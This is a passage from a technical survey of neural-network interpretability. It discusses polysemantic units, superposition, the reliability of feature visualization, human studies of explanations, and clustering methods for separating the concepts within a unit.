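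This method needs no photographs, so the variety in its results can't come from the starting images, as it could in the 2016 work, but it can come from the diversity term. If a unit ignores the background, the term favours a different background in each picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that the pressure to differ can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes, and that the pictures may differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the method doesn't clearly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls, as one might want. They thought that grouping photographs, as Wei and colleagues had done, splits a unit's facets more naturally but may be less useful for predicting what the network will do with other data. The diversity term can also take many forms, and they had little understanding of which works best.

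### Dog fur, balls and unit 55

They applied the method to InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, whose nine main blocks run from mixed3a to mixed5b. An ordinary synthesized picture for unit 143 of mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they added the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which might have looked like evidence of a second, unrelated concept without the extra pictures.

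Unit 9 of mixed5a responded to many kinds of ball. Unit 55 of mixed4e was harder to describe because its pictures showed cats and foxes but also cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called such units "strange mixtures of ideas" and concluded that single units are not necessarily the right units of meaning for understanding a network. The mixture was visible in the synthesized pictures as well as in photographs, unlike in 2016.

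According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, units that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d. In mixed4e, many units either distinguish particular animal species or react to several things that usually still look alike. In mixed5b, the last block, most pictures are "nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to match any particularly meaningful idea. This resembles the 2016 contrast between lower and higher hidden layers, but it is based on browsing the pictures rather than counting units.

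### The word and its two definitions

The word "polysemantic" was in use by March 2020, when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*. Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 keynote talk. The essay's glossary lists both new terms and uncommon ones without marking which are new, so it doesn't show whether anyone had used the word for units before.

The main text describes polysemantic neurons as ones that "respond to multiple unrelated inputs". The glossary instead defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables", and calls the opposite "pure". A latent variable is an underlying property that differs between images, such as whether they contain a cat.

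The two definitions can classify the same unit differently. Most people would call a turtle's shell and a truck's wheel unrelated inputs, but if a unit responds to both because of their round outlines, one latent variable explains both responses. That unit is polysemantic under the main text's definition but pure under the glossary's. The glossary's definition better suits the question that Nguyen and colleagues left open, because it concerns what the unit detects rather than how people classify objects. It is also harder to apply, since nobody has a complete list of latent variables to check a unit against. Neither definition specifies how strong a response must be to count.

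*Zoom In* uses unit 55 as its standard example, and the list of things that activate it has become cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A cat's face and legs are related, so the unit has three facets but arguably only two concepts. Olah and colleagues argue that it does not respond to something cats and cars share, because the synthesized pictures contain eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not "some subtle shared feature". The pictures are good evidence that all these things raise the activation, but weaker evidence against a shared feature, because people looking at a picture with whiskers and a bumper will notice the cat and the car first.

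Olah and colleagues cared about polysemantic units because they wanted to understand networks by reading the weights between units. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. They hoped to "unfold" such networks into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic units.

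### A car feature among dog detectors

Olah and colleagues based their explanation of polysemantic units on a circuit, their word for a group of features and the weights that connect them. Unit 447 of mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its input and for wheels in the lower part. They found that in the next block, mixed4d, the car signal spreads to several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors, including 417, 277 and 241, rather than going to another pure car detector.

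They argued from this that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a pure car unit and then mixed its signal with others. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, the mixture might have been unavoidable. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it frees units for more important tasks. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

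An invented example shows how that could work. Units A, B and C each detect one kind of dog, and a car excites all three. Units in the next layer then calculate

dog A = max(0, A − B − C) and car = max(0, A + B + C − 2).

| Photograph | A, B, C | Result for dog A | Result for car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog of kind A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

With similar formulas for the other two dogs, three units store four features, and the next layer identifies each one correctly if it appears alone. When a dog and a car appear together, the next layer fails to detect the dog. Replacing negative values with zero is essential, since a car would otherwise give −1 for dog A. More generally, Black and colleagues say it is hard to see how a purely linear network could store features in overlapping directions without this interference harming its performance.

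A direction here is a particular mixture of a layer's units, such as "A, B and C equally" for the car. In a layer of n units, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with hundreds of units could therefore represent many more features, with much less interference, than the layer in the example.

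The circuit supports only part of this account. It shows the car signal entering dog units, but *Zoom In* doesn't identify a later unit that recovers the car from their combined activity. It is also the only such circuit in the essay. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata has since rejected this reading, which he and Olah had developed together, as well as the standard reading of unit 55.

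### Hard cases for the definitions

Polysemantic units are easy to confuse with three related ideas:

| Term | What it describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| multifaceted | a unit | visibly different types of image excite it |
| polysemantic | a unit | it responds to several unrelated concepts |
| distributed code | the representation of a concept | many units carry it together |
| superposition | a layer | it stores more features than it has units |

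The glossary in *Zoom In* treats polysemantic features as a special case of multifaceted ones, which also include the dog-head detector. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that is harder to classify. It responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have unrelated uses but similar shapes. Photographs of dishes and hats alone can't show whether the unit is pure, responding to that shape in any object, or polysemantic, having learned dishes and hats separately. A photograph of another object with the same shape could. Another unit in the same block responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments such as guitars, and it is less obvious what shape these would share.

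In language models, whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on whether one looks at its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to produce the name "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who study another language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly note that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, so they classify units mainly by their role in the network's calculations.

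Some researchers drop the requirement that the concepts be unrelated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a unit as polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, the 30% of units most active for positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active for negative ones. But a unit that detects film reviews in general would be highly active for both classes despite having only one meaning. Two random selections of 30% of the units would also overlap by 30% on average.

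A distributed code doesn't require polysemantic units. In the earlier example with turtles, trucks and sharks, all three units could be pure, yet none would identify a turtle without the others. Polysemantic units, however, usually do go together with some kind of distributed code. If unit 55 responds equally to a cat and a car, its activation alone doesn't show which is present, so a network that distinguishes them must use other units too. The exception would be a unit whose response helps later layers in the same way for both concepts, for example by ruling out a third.

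### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units, not another name for them. If a layer gives every unit a share in more features than there are units, some units must respond to several features. But units can also be polysemantic when a layer has plenty of room. Suppose two units keep their negative values and calculate

u₁ = cat + car and u₂ = cat − car.

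Both units respond to cats and cars, but a later layer can recover "cat" as (u₁ + u₂)/2 and "car" as (u₁ − u₂)/2, even when both are present. There are two features and two units, and the features' directions are at right angles, so the layer stores each feature across both units without superposition.

For hidden units that replace negative values with zero, u₂ would lose its response to a car without a cat. Such units can use other mixtures, for instance

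u₁ = 2·cat + car and u₂ = cat + 2·car,

from which "cat" is (2u₁ − u₂)/3. There are still only two features, but their directions now overlap. Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses a geometric definition that requires directions that are not at right angles and a stated way of recovering the features. These two units satisfy it. The survey treats the presence of more recoverable features than units as a stronger claim that needs its own evidence, and that stronger claim is what most people mean when they say that networks run out of units. A list of the things that excite each unit establishes neither.

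A mixture can also arise by accident. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on simplified networks with at least as many units as features, so every feature could have had its own direction. The random starting weights can place two features in the basin of attraction of the same unit. Noise during training, or a penalty that favours few active units, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues call this mechanism incidental polysemanticity. They established it in the simplified networks and also observed it in trained models.

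A rough calculation shows why spare units don't prevent such accidents. If each of d features is assigned to one of m units at random, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is d(d − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 units, about five pairs share a unit, even though at least 900 units are unused. With 1,000 features and 4,096 units, the size of fc6, the expected number is about 122. Real training doesn't assign features at random, but the example shows that the number of collisions falls only gradually as a layer grows.

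The accidental origin also weakens the argument from the car circuit. The pure car unit in mixed4c shows that the network could separate cars from dogs, but the weights leading into mixed4d also started out random. The car signal could have mixed with the dog detectors by chance and stayed there because it did little harm. Evidence that the network benefits from the mixture would have to show that it stores more features this way than it otherwise could.

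### Single units against random directions

If features can lie in any direction, single units may not deserve attention. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared single units with random mixtures of units and suggested that they don't. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlexNet with the same result, but they showed only a few rows of images and gave no counts.

There is a simple reason why such rows look coherent. If two photographs have nearly the same layer code φ, the difference between their scores for a direction v is

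⟨φ(x), v⟩ − ⟨φ(y), v⟩ = ⟨φ(x) − φ(y), v⟩,

which is small for every v of moderate length. When one photograph of a spotted dog comes out on top, others with similar codes will come out near the top too. The shared theme then shows that the layer gives similar codes to similar photographs, which doesn't depend on the direction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area the two covered. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that the ranking of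 networks was stable under other thresholds. As a check, they asked raters to judge labels for the conv5 channels that people could interpret. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by other people.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognize places, replacing each channel with a mixture of all 256. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere, the number should have stayed about the same. The rotation loses no information. A later layer can reverse it by applying the transpose Qᵀ first, so the rotated network can classify photographs exactly as before.

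The extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the rotation ten times for networks trained on places and on ImageNet, and the count dropped for both. It also tested whether later layers can learn from rotated channels, by training new fully connected layers on top of fixed convolutional layers. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Alignment with single units therefore seems to make little difference to how well the later layers can learn the task, though it makes the network much easier for people to interpret.

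This is much stronger evidence than the rows of images from 2013, and it suggests that single units are more likely to be interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found the two results compatible, since in their experience random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. Well-chosen directions can also be meaningful. When they added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, they got a black-and-white mosaic. A comparison with random rotations can't rule out that some carefully chosen set of directions would be easier to interpret than the units.

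The count also does not show that each unit responds to only one concept. A unit could pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the label with the best match. A unit that responded to both cats and cars could therefore have counted as a cat detector.

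## Can synthesized images be trusted to show what excites a unit?

The argument that unit 55 responds to cats and cars for separate reasons relies largely on synthesized pictures. But for the fc6 and fc7 units examined in 2016, photographs revealed unrelated responses that the synthesized pictures mostly hid. To decide which to believe when they disagree, we need to know what each can show.

### Causes and correlates

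*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis can separate what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with the cause. If a unit detected only dog collars, its top photographs would nearly all show dogs. Gradient ascent would draw collars without dogs, because the gradient for each pixel measures how the activation would change if only that pixel changed, and it would be zero for every pixel of fur. Photographs could show that the unit responds to the collar rather than the dog only if the collection included a collar without a dog.

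Photographs have the advantage of being the kind of input the network has to handle. If a truck excites a unit nearly as much as a turtle does, the unit sends a strong signal to later layers whenever a truck appears. A synthesized picture shows only that some image excites the unit, possibly one that no camera would produce.

*Feature Visualization* places these options on a scale from ascent without a regularizer to a search through photographs. Stronger regularization makes the pictures more realistic but brings back the misleading correlations. For example, if a unit responds to a dog's collar, a program that can draw only realistic scenes will probably draw the dog too.

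### What an image generator adds

The image generator that Nguyen and colleagues introduced later in 2016 is far towards the realistic end. Their program searches for a code h that a fixed network G, trained beforehand on photographs, turns into an exciting image. Leaving out the regularizer, it looks for

h* = arg max a(G(h)).

The gradient that guides the search has two factors:

∂a/∂h = (∂G/∂h)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x.

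The second factor, ∂a/∂x, depends on the unit and shows which pixel changes would raise its activation. The first depends only on the generator and determines which pixel changes are possible and which occur together. If G learned from photographs in which only dogs wore collars, improving the collar may also improve the dog, even though ∂a/∂x is zero at the fur pixels.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), by several of the same researchers, aimed for more variety. As *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains, the method adds a prior on the code and lets users exchange both the prior and the condition that the image has to meet. For a class c, the quantity to raise is

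log p(h) + log p(c | G(h)).

The first term favours codes typical of real images, and the second favours images that the classifier assigns to class c. Sampling codes according to this sum, instead of only maximizing it, gives many different images of one class. *Feature Visualization* reports that this works very well, though it can be tricky.

But much of the variety comes from the prior. Suppose a classifier gives red and yellow peppers the same probability of being peppers. The second term is then equal for both, so the ratio of red to yellow peppers among the samples depends only on p(h). If the prior makes red peppers nine times as common as yellow ones, the samples will contain about nine times as many of them. A facet that is absent from the prior won't appear at all.

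Recent methods use more powerful generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a picture that excites the chosen unit. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model and adjust the latent code directly, without a separate search for each image. These pictures look natural mostly because of the generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object to using generators because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study.

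A weak response can reveal what the prior contributes to an image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski synthesized images for a feature that was active at three stages of a diffusion model's image generation. At two stages, the images reached activations of 6.7 and 3.4 and showed a human figure, as did the matching examples from their dataset. At the third, the activation reached only 1.8, and the images were plain and resembled the prior. With a more realistic prior, the third set of images might have looked like another facet.

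*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) avoids a learned generator. Its method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave at a natural level, and adjusts only the positions of the crests. This gives the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail without supplying any information about objects such as dogs or collars. The images are less realistic as a result, and Görgün and colleagues found that they still contained many repeated patterns.

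### Steering a picture towards a chosen theme

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different forms. A "Spider-Man" unit, for example, responds to the costumed character, spiders and the written word "spider". OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes such units as extreme examples of multifaceted ones.

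To show the forms separately, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, building on the earlier diversity term. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations in a lower layer, to recognize a theme such as faces or text. In outline, the program then maximizes

a(x) + λ·p(x),

where p(x) is the probe's score and λ sets its influence. Running it once for each theme gives a face picture and a text picture for the same unit.

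A face in the synthesized image is weak evidence that faces excite the unit, because the face probe also raises the total for faces. Suppose a written name gives the unit an activation of 6 and a probe score of 0, while a face gives an activation of 0 and a probe score of 1. With λ = 10, the name's total is 6 and the face's is 10, so the program selects an image that doesn't excite the unit. A version that counts only the lower-layer activations that influence the unit would reduce this risk. With either version, researchers can check a(x) by itself for the finished image.

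The method also can't reveal a theme that nobody thought to train a probe for. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit by looking at dataset examples. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that feature visualization was hard to make work at all on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Tests with human participants

If an image shows what excites a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it least, either all synthesized or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly excited the channel.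 One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

The first experiment had ten participants and the second had 23. Participants gave more correct answers with photographs than with synthesized images, and in the first experiment they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially clear pictures made no significant difference.

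However, people can do well on the test by knowing what correlates with a unit's activation, even if they don't know what causes it. If dogs wear collars in both the examples and the test, someone who mistakes a collar detector for a dog detector will still choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict responses to natural images. This is a fair defence of the test, but it doesn't address the main argument for synthesis.

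Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Knowing that the collar matters and the rest of the dog doesn't should help with this choice.

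| Test | Synthesized examples | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, nine of each kind | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one exciting example | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthesized images helped in the third test, but not significantly more than photographs did, even though the test was designed to bring out the advantage of synthesis. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained most visible, without knowing anything about the unit, scored 63%. The test is coarse, since a large square can hide both a dog's collar and half its head.

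In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first kind of test to 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthesized images for every network. They made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the top. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthesized examples and also dropped sharply with photographs.

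This drop matters for facets because images of a weaker facet may be common at the 99th percentile but absent from the top nine. Zimmermann and colleagues considered it unlikely that the two levels reflect different behaviour, because each unit's activations formed one smooth peak without a separate group at the top. But several facets can also produce a single peak, for example if turtles give activations from 2 to 10 and divers from 1 to 8. The results don't show that weaker facets caused the drop either, since a faint version of the same feature is also harder to recognize.

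Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this type of test. They replaced the most exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should have revealed almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the least exciting examples to eliminate the wrong answer. This flaw makes comparisons between networks unreliable, but it can't fully explain why photographs did better than synthesized pictures, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the least exciting examples. Colin and colleagues' new tests show people a synthesized picture and nine photographs together, so they provide no new comparison between the two.

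### Networks that produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that synthesized pictures had nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. Suppose unit F detects feathers and unit D detects doughnuts. They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the course of synthesis. With a very large constant k, the other new units are

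B = max(0, D − k·E),
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E)),
A = B + C.

For a photograph, the large constant switches off B, so A equals F and responds to feathers. During gradient ascent, E is 0 and C is off instead, so A equals D and the synthesized image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to every class unit in InceptionV1, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needed no classifier. The synthesized images excited units far more than any photograph did, so the method added a signal that stays at zero over the range of activation that photographs produce. The images synthesized for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

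These constructions prove that such a mismatch is possible, but not that it occurs in CaffeNet, which nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues looked for one in an unaltered InceptionV1 by comparing the layer codes of synthesized pictures and photographs for its class units. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a synthesized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

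Geirhos and colleagues concluded that synthesized images don't explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that synthesized images reach a high activation by a largely different route. An image of a collar without a dog would also produce an unusual pattern of activations in a layer, because it leaves out what usually appears with a collar. However, Geirhos and colleagues expected at least the detectors for parts of objects to respond similarly to synthesized and natural images, and it is hard to see why a good synthesized image of a cat would not excite those detectors.

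Their theoretical result concerns what anyone can infer from the most and least exciting images and the activations they produce. For a neural network in general, no rule based on this information can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than always guessing halfway between the two activations. Two invented units show the difficulty, where t and d measure how well an image shows a turtle and a diver, from 0 to 1:

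P = 0.9·t + 0.1·d and Q = 0.1·t + 0.9·d.

Units P and Q both reach their maximum of 1 when the image shows a perfect turtle and a perfect diver, and their minimum of 0 when it shows neither. Perfect synthesis would therefore produce the same pictures for both units, even though a photograph of a turtle alone gives 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q.

This limits what can be guaranteed, but it is compatible with the 82% that people achieved in practice. Nine top photographs don't guarantee much either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that others have manipulated those too. But a researcher who has photographs can run the turtle through the network, along with thousands of images that have weaker activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

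### Pictures that imitate the top photographs

Görgün and colleagues responded to these problems with VITAL, a method that matches distributions of activations instead of maximizing a unit's activation. For a hidden unit, VITAL takes the 50 image patches that excite it most and records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers. It then synthesizes an image that produces a similar distribution, giving more weight to activations that LRP identifies as relevant to the unit.

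In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. For hidden units, participants rated how well an image matched the unit's top patches, which favours VITAL because it is designed to imitate those patches. A more independent check compared activations in 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50. A randomly chosen synthesized image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from the unit's top 50 about 26% of the time for MACO, 31% for the standard method and 56% for VITAL.

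The first two figures are surprising for methods that try to maximize activation, and they conflict with the very high activations that Geirhos and colleagues exploited. Differences in image size and other settings may explain the conflict. These figures are a good reason to publish each picture with its activation.

A high activation doesn't make a picture clear, though. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes pictures made for a model of brain activity. For a region known to respond to faces, the picture with the highest activation was not the most face-like. The study recommends choosing representative pictures by eye, but for a unit whose function is unknown, this could favour whatever the researcher expects to see.

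VITAL also depends on photographs for its facets. It averages the sorted activations of its 50 patches, so turtles and divers in the same set would give a mixed target. For polysemantic units, Görgün and colleagues therefore first cluster 1,000 patches with k-means, much as the 2016 method did. VITAL's target influences the image throughout the search, whereas the 2016 clusters affected only the starting image. This should prevent a cluster of trucks from producing an image of a turtle, but it also makes the image a weaker test of whether the patches in a cluster belong together.

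### Which facets survive on photographs alone

The photographs for the "restaurant" unit are still evidence that it responds to both dining rooms and plates of food, because Nguyen and colleagues chose them by activation. They chose the photographs for the "movie theater" unit by label, so a researcher would have to check that both seats and façades give high activations before drawing the same conclusion about that unit.

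The mixed responses in fc6 and fc7 also remain valid evidence, as do the dog and flower responses of conv5's channel 2, because all of these were responses to real images. The hybrid picture for unit 22 is no longer evidence that the unit mixes concepts, but the argument did not depend on that picture.

The claim that variety grows from conv3 upwards loses most of its support, and so does the argument that unit 55 doesn't respond to something cats and cars share. The "bell pepper" unit may have a facet for stuffed peppers after all, if photographs of them excite it strongly.

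Photographs alone can therefore show many of the responses, but not what causes them. A photograph of a truck can show that unit 22 responds to that image, but the unit could be responding to the truck, its round wheels or the road beneath it.

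## Counting and separating the concepts in one unit

Photographs can show that a unit responds to both turtles and trucks, but not how many concepts it responds to in total. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten for every unit and left the true number of facets as an open question. Later researchers have tried to derive this number from the data, and some have divided units into parts that each respond to one concept.

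### Why ten clusters don't mean ten facets

K-means places its centres to minimise the squared distances between the points and their centres. Adding a cluster practically always reduces these distances, so a better fit is no reason to think the extra cluster is real. Suppose points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gaps. Their average squared distance from a single centre is 1/12. Dividing the line into k equal segments, each with its own centre, reduces this average to 1/(12k²). Two clusters therefore reduce it by 75% and ten clusters by 99%, although the points form no groups.

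K-means can also leave a mixed group undivided. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the largest cluster for a class may be large because it is "amorphous", not because it contains the most typical photographs.

The 2016 method runs k-means on a t-SNE map, and the map can introduce errors. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. In one of its examples, the map shows two obvious clusters although all the data points are nearly the same distance apart. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) reports that t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Changing the settings didn't solve this, because a map that scores better on t-SNE's objective can show the clusters less well. *Stochastic Cluster Embedding* (2021) reports that a variant of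 t-SNE that pulls neighbours together more strongly can break real clusters into pieces.

Running k-means on the 50 numbers from the PCA step would avoid the map's errors, but someone would still have to choose k, and there may be no right choice. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that it can be impossible to tell whether a set of points is one cluster or two smaller ones.

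### The ostrich unit's lizards and leopards

The number of facets also depends on how many photographs one includes. For the "ostrich" class unit, Nguyen and colleagues found clusters of other birds and of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, besides the lizards and leopards. A caption in the supplement confirms that the photographs came from the validation set, which has only 50 ostriches.

The supplement gives the cut-off of 1,000 photographs for hidden units, but for class units it only mentions clustering "far more than 9 images". If the cut-off was the same, at least 950 of the ostrich unit's photographs had a different label. Each starting image averages 15 photographs from one cluster, so 50 ostrich photographs could fill at most three of the ten averages. The other seven would have to include photographs with other labels, even if the unit ranked every ostrich above every other photograph.

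A perfect ostrich detector could therefore also have a lizard facet, because lizards could be the images it ranks highest after all the ostriches. The training set has about 1,300 photographs of ostriches, so if the top 1,000 images came from that set, they could all be ostriches. The lizard facet would then disappear without any change to the unit.

It is harder to dismiss another observation in the supplement, that the nine photographs that most activate a class unit usually include at least one from another class. At most eight photographs of the right class can rank above that one, so it activates the unit more than at least 42 of the right class's 50 photographs do. One photograph isn't a facet, though, and some of these photographs from other classes may also contain the object that the unit detects, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes.

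Nguyen and colleagues tried lower cut-offs for hidden units, down to 25 photographs. This was a sensible range, because a perfect class unit would keep only its own class at a cut-off of 0.1%, or 50 photographs. They saw no improvement, but they seem to have judged this from the synthesized pictures, which are a poor guide here. Gradient ascent for the ostrich unit turned even averages of other animals into ostriches, so removing the lizards might not have changed the pictures much.

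### Peacocks and vans

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, replaced the fixed number of clusters with a limit on how different the photographs in one cluster may be. They studied a late layer of the network Inception V3 with 2,048 channels, using 130 ImageNet photographs per class. A photograph's layer code consists of each channel's average activation over all positions. For each unit, their method works as follows:

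1. Take the 100 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Treat each photograph as its own cluster, then keep merging the two closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold, which they set to 15.
3. Run k-means with the resulting number of clusters, remove outliers, and drop any cluster with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the layer codes in each remaining cluster and scale the average to length 1. This is the concept vector v.

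The inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩ measures how strongly a new photograph x shows the concept. Unit 5 responded most to peacocks and vans, and the method gave it two concept vectors. Unit 27 responded to toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Unit 16 responded to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object but produced only one cluster, so the method doesn't always split a unit that responds to different objects.

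Unit 1 resembles the "something underwater" unit of 2016. At the threshold of 15, it has one concept vector for scuba divers and one for general underwater scenes, such as coral. The two clusters merge above a threshold of about 17. O'Mahony and colleagues let the user decide how finely to separate concepts, which is practical, but the method therefore doesn't determine how many concepts a unit has.

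The range of thresholds that gives the same number of clusters may be more informative than the number at a threshold of 15. Unit 35, which responds to apples and sports scenes, has two clusters at any threshold from about 16 to 28. Unit 1, which responds to divers and coral, has two only from about 14 to 17. Apples and sports are therefore much more clearly separated in this layer than divers and coral.

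Eight people, three of them experts, tested the concept vectors of the first eight units. They always identified the image that came from a different concept vector, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The only objection was that "sinusoidal" would be better than "curvy". This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but it doesn't show whether the concepts in a unit are unrelated, because people could probably tell related concepts such as divers and coral apart as easily as unrelated ones such as peacocks and vans.

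O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the photographs in a cluster match its concept vector much better than they match the direction of the original unit. This was bound to happen, because the concept vector is the average of the cluster's codes scaled to length 1, and no other vector of that length has a higher average dot product with those codes.

### Separating photographs by what activated the unit

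A layer code describes the whole photograph, including things that don't affect the unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore clustered the contributions that a unit receives from the layer below. If Aᵢ is the activation of unit i in that layer, its contribution to the activation a is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂a/∂Aᵢ.

For an active unit that adds up weighted inputs, this is simply each input multiplied by its weight. An invented unit shows why it matters. The unit has a weight of 2 for feathers, 2 for van windows and 0 for grass:

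| Photograph | Inputs (feathers, windows, grass) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| peacock on grass | 1, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| peacock on gravel | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| van on grass | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 0 |

The peacock on grass is closer to the van (a distance of 1.4) than to the other peacock (3) when we compare inputs. When we compare contributions instead, the two peacocks are identical and the van is 2.8 away. Similarly, for a real unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the photographs had very different layer codes depending on whether they also showed airplanes or boats.

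Dreyer and colleagues applied k-means to the contributions for each unit's top 100 photographs. They call each cluster a "virtual" unit, because the network stays the same and a new photograph is assigned to the nearest cluster. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, they separated lipstick from wild boar, printed letters from orcas, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

To test the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to compare the crops. The clusters based on contributions were tighter and further apart than those based on layer codes, with any number of clusters from two to five. This test relies on CLIP's measure of similarity, which may differ from the network's. For example, CLIP separated dog ears from toy windmills for a unit that, according to the researchers, seems to respond to triangular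 shapes.

The main experiments always used two clusters, so even a unit that responded only to seashores was split into two virtual units, while unit 1177 seemed to need three. To find the units worth splitting, Dreyer and colleagues measured how much more alike the crops were within clusters than between them. The difference was larger for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 units, and they concluded that most of the others were rather monosemantic (had one concept). By contrast, O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the units they analysed. The two studies used different networks and different standards for what counts as a separate concept, so their disagreement is hard to interpret.

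### Dividing the weights of a unit

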